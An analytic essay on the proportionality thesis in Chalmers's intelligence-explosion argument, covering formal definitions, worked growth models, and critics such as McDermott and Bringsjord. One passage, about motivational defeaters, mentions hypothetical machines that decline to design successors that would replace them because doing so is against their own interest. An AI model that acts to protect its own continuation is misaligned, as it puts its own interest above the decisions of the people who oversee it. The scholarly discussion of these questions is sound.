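# The proportionality thesis: does each gain in intelligence bring an equal gain in the ability to design intelligence?

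## The argument that smarter machines will design still smarter ones

The proportionality thesis is the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in *The Singularity* (2010), where he asked whether machines somewhat more intelligent than any human would lead to vastly more intelligent ones. He called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument that they would. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise to far-greater-than-human intelligence through systems that design better systems. Many also call it "the singularity", though that word has several other uses.

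If the thesis is true, machines only modestly better than human designers could start a long series of improvements. If it is false, the first machines to outdo human designers might design slightly better successors, and those successors might improve on themselves by even less, until progress nearly stopped.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) held that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build one with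 the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Later writers quote a shorter version of the argument, from Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

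Given the definition, the first step is hard to fault. Suppose humans build an ultraintelligent machine, M. Because M is a better designer than they are, the best machine M could design is more intelligent than the best machine humans could design. Since M is one of the machines humans could design, M could design a machine more intelligent than itself.

Good's definition does not settle whether that new machine, M2, can do the same again. Like M, M2 surpasses humans at design, but this implies only that M2 could build something better than humans could, and a copy of M2 would meet that description. For the improvement to continue, each new machine has to be a better designer than the one that built it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good, and its account of machines improving machines includes cases where the gains quickly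 fizzle out.

### Chalmers's sequence

Chalmers restated the argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they thought was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued in three steps: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He based the first step on the prospect of emulating a human brain and on the fact that evolution has already produced human intelligence, and the second on the observation that people can usually improve their methods of making software. The proportionality thesis enters only at the third step, so accepting or rejecting it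 does not depend on whether or when one expects human-level AI.

For the third step, let AI1 be the first AI+, and let AI0 be its creator, whether human or machine. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system counts as *significantly* more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI2 is a system that AI1 creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI1, AI3 is related to AI2 in the same way, and so on. Each step in which a system designs its successor is a generation.

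So far these are only labels, which may not apply to anything. A claim about design is supposed to guarantee that they do: if a system is significantly more intelligent than its predecessor, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its predecessor could create.

Suppose AI0 scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and AI1 scores 110, so that δ is 10. By the claim about design, AI1 can create a system that scores at least 10 points higher than anything AI0 could create. AI0 created AI1, so the best system AI0 could create scores at least 110. AI1 can therefore create a system, AI2, that scores at least 120. AI2 is at least 10 points ahead of AI1, so the claim applies again, and AI2 can create AI3, which scores at least 130.

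Mathematicians call this pattern induction. If the first case holds and each case implies the next, every case holds. Because each generation adds at least a fixed minimum, enough generations will reach any finite level. If superintelligence began at 1,000 on the invented scale, AI90 would reach it. Summarising the proof in *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) stressed that the process can start with a machine able to produce an only slightly more capable successor, provided that the proportionality thesis holds.

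Most of the other steps in the argument are true by definition. The claim about design is the substantive one, and the proportionality thesis is the general assumption behind it.

### How much better is a better designer?

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that a more intelligent machine will be a better designer, but it doesn't establish how much better. Suppose that a designer with an intelligence of 100 can build a machine at 110, which can build one at 115, which can build one at 117.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in this line is more intelligent than its creator, and a better designer too, since it builds something its creator could not. Yet no machine in the line reaches 120, so smarter machines could keep designing smarter ones forever without producing superintelligence.

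The proportionality thesis fills this gap by putting a lower bound on the improvement. The bound uses the *design function*, D(x), which is the intelligence of the most intelligent system that a designer of intelligence x can create. A mouse cannot build an intelligent system of any kind, so D is effectively zero at a mouse's level of intelligence. If the best human designers can build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, D is slightly greater than x at their level.

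In these terms Good's first step is that D(x) is greater than x once x is high enough, and the idea that smarter machines are better designers is that D(x) rises as x rises. The thesis is a claim about how steeply it rises. Let x go from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. If the best achievable design goes from 110 to 121, that is also a gain of 10%, and the thesis holds for this pair of designers. If the best achievable design goes only from 110 to 115, the gain is less than 5% and the thesis fails, even though the second designer is plainly the better of the two. (The notation simplifies a good deal. It treats all designers of equal intelligence as equally able, and it holds fixed their tools, their budget and what they can learn from earlier work.)

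A parody of Good's argument shows how easily one can overlook the question of amount. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers describes how a teacher in a Berkeley audience applied the argument to teaching. Define a superteacher as a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Hardly anyone will believe this conclusion. Chalmers doubted that ordinary training could produce a superteacher. He also doubted proportionality, since a teacher who is 10% better than another will not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better as teachers. He thought proportionality arguably fails for ordinary teachers, and that the limits of the human brain may force diminishing returns for extraordinary ones.

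A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply, as Chalmers allowed, that designing an AI differs from teaching in exactly these respects. That may well be right, but it is a claim about AI design in particular, and it does not follow from the form of Good's argument.

### Being able to, and doing it

D(x) is the best that a designer *could* create, which Chalmers distinguished from what the designer actually creates. He held that a system with the capacity to do something will do it if it has enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He used the term "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban, a shortage of energy or money, or a lack of interest. He concluded that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters.

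In 1962, Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers later judged such motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Humans might decide not to build AI+, and AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because their designers had made them that way or because they saw that successors were not in their interest.

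None of this counts against the proportionality thesis. If every machine above human level refused to design another, D would be unchanged. A person can therefore fully accept the thesis and still expect no intelligence explosion. Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is sometimes unclear. A designer without the computers to build its best design could be described either way.

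The thesis by itself supports a rise in intelligence, but not necessarily a rapid one, which is what "explosion" usually means. The induction is over generations of machines, and a generation could take a week or a thousand years. Chalmers pointed out that his proof does not establish that superintelligence would come *soon* after AI+. For that he added a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so that the later steps will take much less time than the first. He also distinguished speed from intelligence. On his account, running faster does not make a machine more intelligent, so the argument from ever-faster researchers needs separate treatment.

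### Three ways the thesis may fail

Chalmers named three ways the thesis might be false. One is an upper limit to intelligence. Near such a limit, a designer could become somewhat more intelligent and still be unable to build anything much better, because almost nothing better is possible. In 1962, Good had considered a much lower limit, at which machines would be superb at retrieving information but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit exists.

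Another obstacle is diminishing returns. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Better designs may still be possible in principle, but each gain in intelligence produces a smaller advance towards them. Chalmers considered this perhaps the most serious obstacle arising from the nature of intelligence itself, rather than from war or unwillingness.

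The thesis might also fail because intelligence and design ability are only weakly connected. A system could far surpass humans at most intellectual tasks but be no better than they are at designing intelligent systems. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whose criticism Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

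Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers discussed "failure of takeoff", the possibility that humans are unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. This would stop the sequence before AI1. The thesis could still be true in that case, because it is about how D changes as x grows, not where D starts.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the 2010 paper and later a symposium of 26 commentaries on it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and found that only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Much of the sceptics' criticism concerned whether machines could match human intelligence at all, given the roles of understanding, embodiment and culture in it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest to addressing the thesis when he objected that ever-smaller gains reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definition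 of δ already sets a minimum gain. He called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he was inclined to think that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences.

As late as 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad found in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that sceptics had often attacked the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach the human level soon. He conceded both points to the hypothesis's proponents for the sake of argument and criticised their assumptions about growth instead.

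## What exactly the thesis says

Chalmers stated the proportionality thesis in several ways, which are not equivalent. In 2010 he claimed that every rise in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability, or perhaps that only "increases of a certain sort" do. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Later restatements differ too. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses "proportionate increases", while the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper uses "at least proportionate". "At least" is the better reading, because the argument still works if the gains are more than proportionate.

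"Proportionate" has a stricter meaning in the thesis than in mathematics, where one quantity is proportional to another if it is always the same multiple of it, even if that multiple is a half. If each percentage gain in intelligence produced half as large a gain in the next design, the gains would run 10%, 5%, 2.5%, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. The multiple therefore has to be at least 1, so that a gain in the designer's intelligence produces at least as large a gain in the design's. The gains could still be measured in either points or percentages.

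### Points or percentages

In the *difference form*, gains are in points. For any two designers with intelligence x and y, where y is the higher,

D(y) − D(x) ≥ y − x.

Under the thesis, the slope of D is at least 1. Equivalently, D(x) − x, the margin by which a designer's best machine surpasses the designer, never shrinks as the designer's intelligence x rises.

In the *ratio form*, gains are in percentages:

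D(y) / D(x) ≥ y / x.

In the ratio form, D(x)/x, the best machine's intelligence as a multiple of its designer's, never falls as the designer's intelligence x rises. Suppose human designers at 100 can build a machine at 110. A designer at 150 can then build a machine at 160 or above under the difference form, and at 165 or above under the ratio form.

Economists relate percentage changes using an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output that a one per cent change in an input causes, with other inputs held fixed. The design elasticity, e, takes a designer's intelligence as the input and the intelligence of its best design as the output. The ratio form is the claim that e is at least 1 at every level of intelligence. The paper's central question is how much a one-unit increase in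 the capabilities of today's AI models adds to the capabilities of the next generation. This is close to the difference form, which would hold for those models if the answer were always one unit or more.

Wherever designers can at least match their own intelligence, the ratio form is the more demanding. If the best design is at least as intelligent as its designer, a 10% gain in the design is at least as many points as a 10% gain in the designer, so the difference form follows. The reverse does not hold. Suppose every designer can build a machine 10 points better than itself. The difference form is true, but the 10 points are a 10% improvement for a designer at 100 and only a 1% improvement for a designer at 1,000, so the ratio form is false. (The two forms also depend on the scale of intelligence, since taking logarithms turns equal percentages into equal steps.)

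The induction over machines at 100, 110, 120 and so on used the difference form. Chalmers noted that an opponent could grant that each generation is more intelligent than the last by δ and still deny that any number of such steps adds up to superintelligence. This position is hard to hold on an ordinary number line, where enough equal steps cover any finite distance. Chalmers ruled it out anyway by treating δ as a ratio and stipulating that superintelligence is some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Repeated multiplication by any fixed number above 1 eventually passes 100. He conceded that the result is interesting only if a system at 100 times the human level, on the chosen scale, would reasonably count as superintelligent.

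### The formal definitions

Chalmers's most careful statement uses ratios throughout. It also avoids the word "intelligence", because he wanted an argument that would survive if no single property deserves that name. In its place he put a capacity G, which could be programming ability, for example. (A full version of the argument also needs some capacity people care about to rise along with G.)

A *parameter* is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if one system scores higher than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. A parameter G *strictly tracks* another parameter H, within some class of systems, if the following holds for any two systems a and b in the class:

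if G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So a system that scores 10% higher than another on G scores at least 10% higher on H as well.

The definition becomes a proportionality thesis when H is the ability to create systems with G. Chalmers wrote this ability as G′ ("G prime"), where G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to anything it creates. If G is intelligence, G′ is the same as the design function D except that it depends on the designer itself, not only on the designer's intelligence, so two equally intelligent systems may have different values of G′.

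Chalmers then called G self-amplifying relative to a starting system x if it meets two conditions:

1. G′(x) > G(x). The starting system can create something that surpasses it.
2. G strictly tracks G′ in all systems *downstream* from x, meaning those that x can reach through a chain of creations in which G rises at every link.

In the argument about superintelligence, x stands for humans. The thesis is restricted to systems downstream from x, which excludes some problem cases such as mice. A mouse's best design scores zero, so ratios between its designs would be meaningless.

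Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose every designer can build a machine 90% as intelligent as itself. A designer that is 10% more intelligent then builds a machine that is 10% more intelligent, so the ratio form holds, but each generation is less intelligent than the one before. Now suppose humans, with intelligence 1, can build a machine with intelligence 1.1, but more intelligent designers can't build anything above 1.1 either. The first condition is true, but the second is false, and improvement ends after one generation.

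The starting system does not have to be human. Chalmers noted that a system far below human level could start the sequence if it could improve itself or design something significantly better. He gave the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" as a theoretical example, but said that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large. Humans remained the clearest example of a system that could start the sequence.

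### The proof, step by step

Let AI0 be us, and suppose that G is self-amplifying relative to us.

1. By the first condition, G′(AI0) > G(AI0). Humans can therefore create a system, AI1, with G(AI1) > G(AI0).
2. Let δ be the ratio G(AI1)/G(AI0), which is greater than 1. If AI1 surpasses us by 10%, δ is 1.1.
3. AI1 has more of G than we do, so the second condition applies to the pair. It gives G′(AI1) ≥ δ × G′(AI0).
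4. We created AI1, so the best system we can create is at least as good as AI1. In symbols, G′(AI0) ≥ G(AI1).
5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give G′(AI1) ≥ δ × G(AI1). AI1 can therefore create a system, AI2, with G(AI2) ≥ δ × G(AI1).
6. The same reasoning applies to AI2 and its creator, and to every later pair. If AIn surpasses its creator by a factor of at least δ, it can create an AIn+1 that surpasses AIn by a factor of at least δ.
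7. After n generations, G(AIn) is at least δ^n × G(AI0). Because δ is greater than 1, this passes any finite level once n is large enough.

Chalmers left step 4 unstated, but the proof depends on it. Strict tracking compares the best designs of two designers, and step 4 turns this into a comparison between a machine and its successor.

The argument relies on the proportionality thesis at step 3 and again at each repetition in step 6. The first use is unusual because it compares a machine with its human designers, while all later uses compare machines with machines. The class in which G strictly tracks G′ therefore has to include humans as well as machines. A critic could accept that more intelligent machines are proportionately better designers and still doubt that the rule holds for the step from people to the first machine.

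Even if AI1 surpasses us by only 1%, the sequence reaches 100 times the human level in 463 generations. The proof requires only that each system build a successor better than itself by a factor of at least δ, not the best successor it can build. Whether systems will do so depends on whether any defeaters prevent it.

### What the forms imply in numbers

A simple family of design functions shows how much depends on the form of the thesis. Let humans score 1, and let

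D(x) = c · x^e.

The constant c is the score of the best machine that humans can build, since D(1) = c. Cunningham and colleagues note that a function that raises its input to a fixed power has a constant elasticity equal to that power. The exponent e is therefore the design elasticity. Let c be 1.1, which means that humans can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves.

If e is 1, D(x) is 1.1 times x, and each generation scores 10% higher than the last. The machines score 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, and the 49th generation is the first to pass 100 times the human level. Under the difference form, each designer need only add 0.1, so D(x) is x + 0.1. The first machine still scores 1.1, but the sequence takes 990 generations to reach 100.

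If e is greater than 1, the percentage gain grows with each generation. With e at 1.1, the first four gains are 10%, 11.1%, 12.2% and 13.5%, and by the 19th generation the gain is 70%. The table compares the three cases, assuming every designer builds the best machine it can.

| | Difference form, steps of 0.1 | Ratio form, e = 1 | Ratio form, e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
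| Generation 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Generation 19 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 131 |
| Generation 49 | 5.9 | 107 | about 6 × 10^43 |
| First generation at 100 or above | 990 | 49 | 19 |

With e at 2, six generations are enough, and their scores are 1.1, 1.33, 1.95, 4.18, 19.2 and 405. Such figures are not forecasts, least of all the one with 44 digits, because they assume that one formula holds at every level. Even under that assumption, no rule of this kind produces an infinite value after a finite number of generations, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows for step-by-step growth in general.

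The gap between 49 and 990 generations affects how soon superintelligence could arrive. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades. If the sequence is to reach 100 in thirty years, each generation could take a little over seven months under the ratio form with e at 1, but only about eleven days under the difference form with steps of 0.1. Anyone who relies on the difference form must therefore assume that machines can design and build their successors much faster.

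### Weaker versions

Chalmers accepted that one might reasonably doubt the thesis holds for all possible systems and all the way to infinity, so he offered several weaker versions of it.

One option is to restrict the thesis to systems with some property φ (phi). The argument then requires that humans can produce a greater-than-human system with φ, and that any such system can produce a significantly better one that also has φ. This concedes that the thesis may be false of intelligent systems in general. Chalmers expected that brains with a biological core might run into limits of speed and architecture, and he doubted that emulating brains more closely would yield more intelligent systems. Neither case is a counterexample to the restricted thesis, so long as some other type of system, perhaps one particular architecture, can continue the sequence. But the defender has to find such a type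 and show that successors will belong to it. People also have to be able to recognise φ independently. If φ just meant "belongs to a line of machines that leads to superintelligence", every machine with φ would trivially have a suitable successor, and the claim that humans can produce one would already contain the whole conclusion.

The thesis can also be limited to one value of δ. For example, design ability might rise in steps, so that every designer from 100 up to just below 110 can build a machine at 110 and nothing better, every designer from 110 up to just below 120 can build one at 120, and so on. The unrestricted thesis would then be false, because a designer at 109 is no better at designing than one at 101. But a designer at least 10 points ahead of another could always build something at least 10 points better, which is enough for the induction. This version allows for small gains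 in intelligence that bring no gain in design ability. However, δ must be no larger than the gain that humans achieve with their first greater-than-human machine, or the induction cannot begin.

A further restriction is on the number of generations. The thesis need not hold forever if it holds for long enough to reach superintelligence. With δ as a ratio and superintelligence at 100 times the human level, the number of generations is the logarithm of 100 to the base δ, which is the number of times one has to multiply by δ to get from 1 to 100. For gains of 10% this is 48.3, hence 49 generations. For gains of 5% it is 95, and for a doubling each time it is 7. Chalmers suggested 100 generations as an example of a limit, which would be enough for any gain of about 5% or more. (If G had to rise a thousandfold before the capacity that people care about became superhuman enough, gains of 10% would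 take 73 generations.)

This last version allows that intelligence may have an upper limit and that returns may eventually collapse, so the objection that nothing in nature grows without bound does not count against it. Critics and defenders have to argue instead about whether the thesis holds across the whole range from the human level to 100 times that level, which is a more definite question than whether growth can continue without limit.

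Chalmers also allowed that G need not be self-amplifying on its own, if high levels of G and of a second capacity together lead to significantly higher levels of each. Programming and chip design might be such a pair, if better chips allowed better programs and vice versa. A defender of the thesis then no longer has to find one capacity that amplifies itself, but takes on a new risk, since a stall in either capacity could stop both.

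### Whether the conclusion requires the thesis

If humans can build a machine more intelligent than themselves and the ratio form of the thesis holds from there on, superintelligence follows, absent defeaters. This does not show that superintelligence requires the thesis to hold.

Suppose the first machine surpasses humans by 10% and every later machine surpasses its creator by only 5%. The ratio form is then false, because the second designer is 10% more intelligent than the first but its best design is only 5% more intelligent than the first's. The sequence still passes 100 times the human level in 94 generations. It will reach that level as long as D(x)/x stays above some fixed number greater than 1 over the relevant range. The thesis guarantees this by ruling out any fall in D(x)/x, which is a stronger condition than necessary. A modest fall in returns would therefore refute the thesis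 without showing that improvement must level off.

In 2012 Chalmers argued that greater speed and greater numbers alone might also produce something very close to superintelligence, even if humans are already close to the best possible algorithms. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This claim is about how much thinking a system does, so it could be true even if D never rose.

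Some defenders argue for a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a colleague, takes the singularity hypothesis to be about a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. It distinguishes a weak version from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If this is right, refuting the proportionality thesis would leave much of the practical concern in place.

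A sequence can grow past every finite level even if its gains shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a sequence in which the nth generation adds only 1/n (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on). Both forms of the thesis are false of this sequence, yet it has no upper limit. It grows so slowly that, starting from 1, it takes more than 10^42 generations to reach 100.

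## When shrinking gains stop at a ceiling

Other sequences of shrinking gains approach a finite ceiling and never pass it, however many generations there are. This happens when the gains shrink quickly enough. The ceiling prevents superintelligence only if it is low enough.

### McDermott's series and the minimum gain

McDermott (2012) called Chalmers's argument unsound in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* because increases that shrink exponentially reach a limit. Chalmers replied that each system in his sequence has to surpass its creator by at least δ.

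Suppose humans score 100 and successive gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The first machine, AI1, scores 110, so δ is a ratio of 1.1. The best machine that AI1 can build scores 115.5. That is only 5% better than AI1, so by definition it is not AI2, and Chalmers's sequence ends at AI1 even though the machines keep improving.

The reply addresses whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. If AI1, AI2, AI3 and all the rest exist, each at least 10% better than the last, they must eventually pass any finite level. McDermott's series is not a counterexample because it does not contain these systems. But defining AI2 doesn't guarantee that anyone can build it. The premise that each AIn can be followed by an AIn+1 rests on the proportionality thesis and, as Chalmers acknowledged, is still open to question.

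Chalmers objected that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to doubt this premise. That is fair, since McDermott showed what would happen if gains shrank exponentially without showing that they will. The premise still needs a defence, though, because a series like McDermott's is logically possible.

### Limits from the theory of computation

McDermott also gave a reason to expect limits. Chalmers had called a method of producing intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. He thought machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming would all qualify. Biological reproduction, the current method of producing human-level intelligence, does not obviously qualify, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem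 (informal statement)*, claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense at all unless P = NP.

P and NP are classes of problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance of it in "polynomial time", meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check whether a given route visits every city on a list and is shorter than 1,000 miles, but finding such a route can be very hard. This problem is among the hardest in NP, which are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

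McDermott's theorem depends on a demanding definition of an extendible method. After each round of improvement, the new program must solve, in polynomial time, all solvable instances of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, which grows with the number of rounds. Such a method would imply that P = NP. To solve an instance of any size, one could run enough rounds to cover that size and then run the resulting program. If the rounds were quick, this procedure would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

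Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion, agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but denied that it matters here. An intelligence explosion requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not to quickly solve every instance of the hardest problems in NP, which humans cannot do either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this rebuttal.

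Chalmers answered that McDermott had mistaken the role of extendible methods. He relied on them only for the step from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every human, for which a small, finite extension is enough. He expected systems to get from there to superintelligence by finding new and better methods as they became more intelligent, not by extending a single method. This answers the objection that each method has a limit, but it leaves open whether the new methods will keep bringing gains of the same size.

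The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued for a ceiling using computability theory, which studies what computers can work out given unlimited time. He claimed that a machine with the power of an ordinary computer can never create a machine in a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human brains do nothing that an ordinary computer could not, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the highest intelligence possible in that class.

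Similarly, the hard problems implied by P ≠ NP can make returns diminish without stopping improvement. Known methods that guarantee the shortest route through a set of cities take roughly twice as long for each extra city, in the worst case. A computer that is twice as fast can therefore handle about one more city in the same time. The number of cities has no ceiling, but each extra one requires adding about as much computing power as all earlier progress provided.

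### When shrinking gains add up to a finite total

If the gains are g1, g2, g3 and so on, written as decimals, then after n generations the latest machine's intelligence is

(1 + g1) × (1 + g2) × … × (1 + gn)

times the starting level. With Chalmers's figures of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the product approaches 1.214. A line that starts at 100 reaches 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9 in its first four generations and never passes 121.4. (When the gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 were in points, the ceiling was 120. Percentages lead slightly higher because each one applies to a larger base.)

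Now let the gain in the nth generation be 10% divided by n. The gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but the product has no ceiling.

| Generation | Each gain half the last | Gains of 10% divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.184 | 1.194 |
| 4 | 1.199 | 1.223 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.330 |
| 100 | 1.214 | 1.667 |
| 1,000 | 1.214 | 2.10 |
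| 1,000,000 | 1.214 | 4.18 |

Growth in the last column is extremely slow. The first doubling takes about 620 generations, and each later doubling multiplies the total number of generations by about 1,024. Reaching 100 times the starting value takes about 6 × 10^19 generations. At one generation per second, that would be nearly two trillion years, well over a hundred times the age of the universe.

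A general rule separates the two cases. If all the gains are positive, the product grows without bound exactly when the sum of the gains does. To see why, let S be the sum of the gains so far and P the product. Then

1 + S ≤ P ≤ exp(S),

where exp is the exponential function. For the first inequality, multiply out the brackets in the product. This gives 1, plus each of the gains, plus further terms that are never negative. For the second, use the fact that 1 + g is never more than exp(g), and multiply these bounds together for all the gains. If S grows past every finite level, then so must P, because P is at least 1 + S. If S stays below some finite number, then P stays below the exponential of that number.

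Halving gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%. The ceiling must therefore lie between 1.2 and exp(0.2), which is about 1.221, as indeed it does. For gains of 10% divided by n, the sum is a tenth of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

Here 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms and the eight after those. Such groups continue forever, so the sum has no upper limit, and neither does the product.

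McDermott spoke of gains that become exponentially smaller. Such gains guarantee a ceiling, but gains that shrink more slowly can also have one. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n squared, the gains are 10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, 0.6% and so on. After the first few generations, these shrink far more slowly than gains that halve each time, but they add up to only 16.4%. Compounded, they make the line level off about 17% above its start.

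The rule applies to an infinite series, so no finite number of gains can show whether the total has a ceiling. The first million gains might follow one pattern and the rest the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses a similar difficulty in predicting a finite-time singularity, in which growth passes every finite level before some fixed date. Returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out such a singularity without strong assumptions about returns beyond that range.

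Superintelligence, though, only requires reaching a particular finite level. A sequence with a ceiling may still reach that level if the ceiling is above it. A sequence with no ceiling may be far too slow to get there in practice, like the one that needs 6 × 10^19 generations.

### How high the ceiling is

We can calculate the ceiling from the design function D(x) = c · x^e. As before, humans score 1 and can build a machine that scores c, and e is the design elasticity. We assume e is positive but less than 1, which makes the ratio form of the thesis false at every level.

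The first machine scores c. The second scores c · c^e, or c^(1+e), and the third scores c^(1+e+e²). In each generation the exponent gains another power of e. Since e is less than 1, the sum 1 + e + e² + … approaches 1/(1 − e), so for c above 1 the scores approach

c^(1/(1−e)).

The ceiling is the level at which D(x) = x, where a designer could build its equal but nothing better. Designers below it can build machines better than themselves. A designer above it, if something outside the line of designers produced one, could not build anything as good as itself.

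If c is 1.1 and e is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.1 squared, or 1.21. This is close to the 1.214 in Chalmers's example because an elasticity of one half nearly halves the percentage gain each time. Larger values of e and c raise the ceiling greatly.

| Design elasticity e | First machine 10% above humans | First machine 50% above humans | First machine at twice the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 4 |
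| 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 0.98 | 117 | about 640 million | about 10^15 |

With c at 1.1 and e at 0.98, the ceiling is about 117 times the human level. If superintelligence starts at 100 times the human level, the line reaches it even though the thesis is false throughout, but it takes 168 generations, compared with 49 when e is 1. If the first machine is 10% above humans, the thesis can fail only very slightly for the line to reach superintelligence, since any elasticity below about 0.979 puts the ceiling below 100 times the human level. The required elasticity falls to about 0.912 if the first machine is 50% above humans, and to about 0.85 if it is at twice the human level.

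These differences would be hard to see early on. With c at 1.1 and e at 0.9, the first four gains are 10%, 9.0%, 8.0% and 7.2%. A researcher with a rough measure of intelligence might well mistake them for steady gains of nearly 10%, but the line will never reach three times the human level.

The formula also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every level, which a measurement at the human level cannot establish. Suppose that every designer can build a machine exactly 0.1 better than itself, as in the earlier example of the difference form. There is then no ceiling, because the elasticity rises towards 1 as the designers improve. But putting the human-level elasticity of about 0.91 into the formula would give a ceiling of about 2.9.

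The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns alone can never halt growth in the standard equations that economists use for technological progress. In those equations, research always adds something to the existing level, and the additions follow a power law, so they never shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. He regards this as a by-product of the equations' simple form, since more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. In D(x) = c · x^e, however, a designer's best machine can be less intelligent than the designer. Knowing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a ceiling without also knowing which kind of model the returns belong to.

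### What would rule out a ceiling below superintelligence

Let T be the level at which superintelligence begins. If the percentage gain at every level up to T is at least some fixed positive amount, there can be no ceiling below T, even if the gains vary or shrink for a while.

If D is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the designer makes only a small change in its best design, a simpler condition is enough: D(x) is greater than x at every level from the human level up to and including T. Assuming each designer builds its best machine, we can prove this by contradiction, starting from the supposition that the line never passes T.

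1. Each machine is better than its designer, so the scores keep rising. By assumption they never pass T.
2. Scores that keep rising but never pass T must approach some level L, which is at most T.
3. Since D is continuous, the scores of the machines' best designs must approach D(L).
4. Those best designs are the next machines in the same line, so their scores also approach L. Hence D(L) = L.
5. But L lies between the human level and T, where D(x) is always greater than x. This is a contradiction, so the line must pass T.

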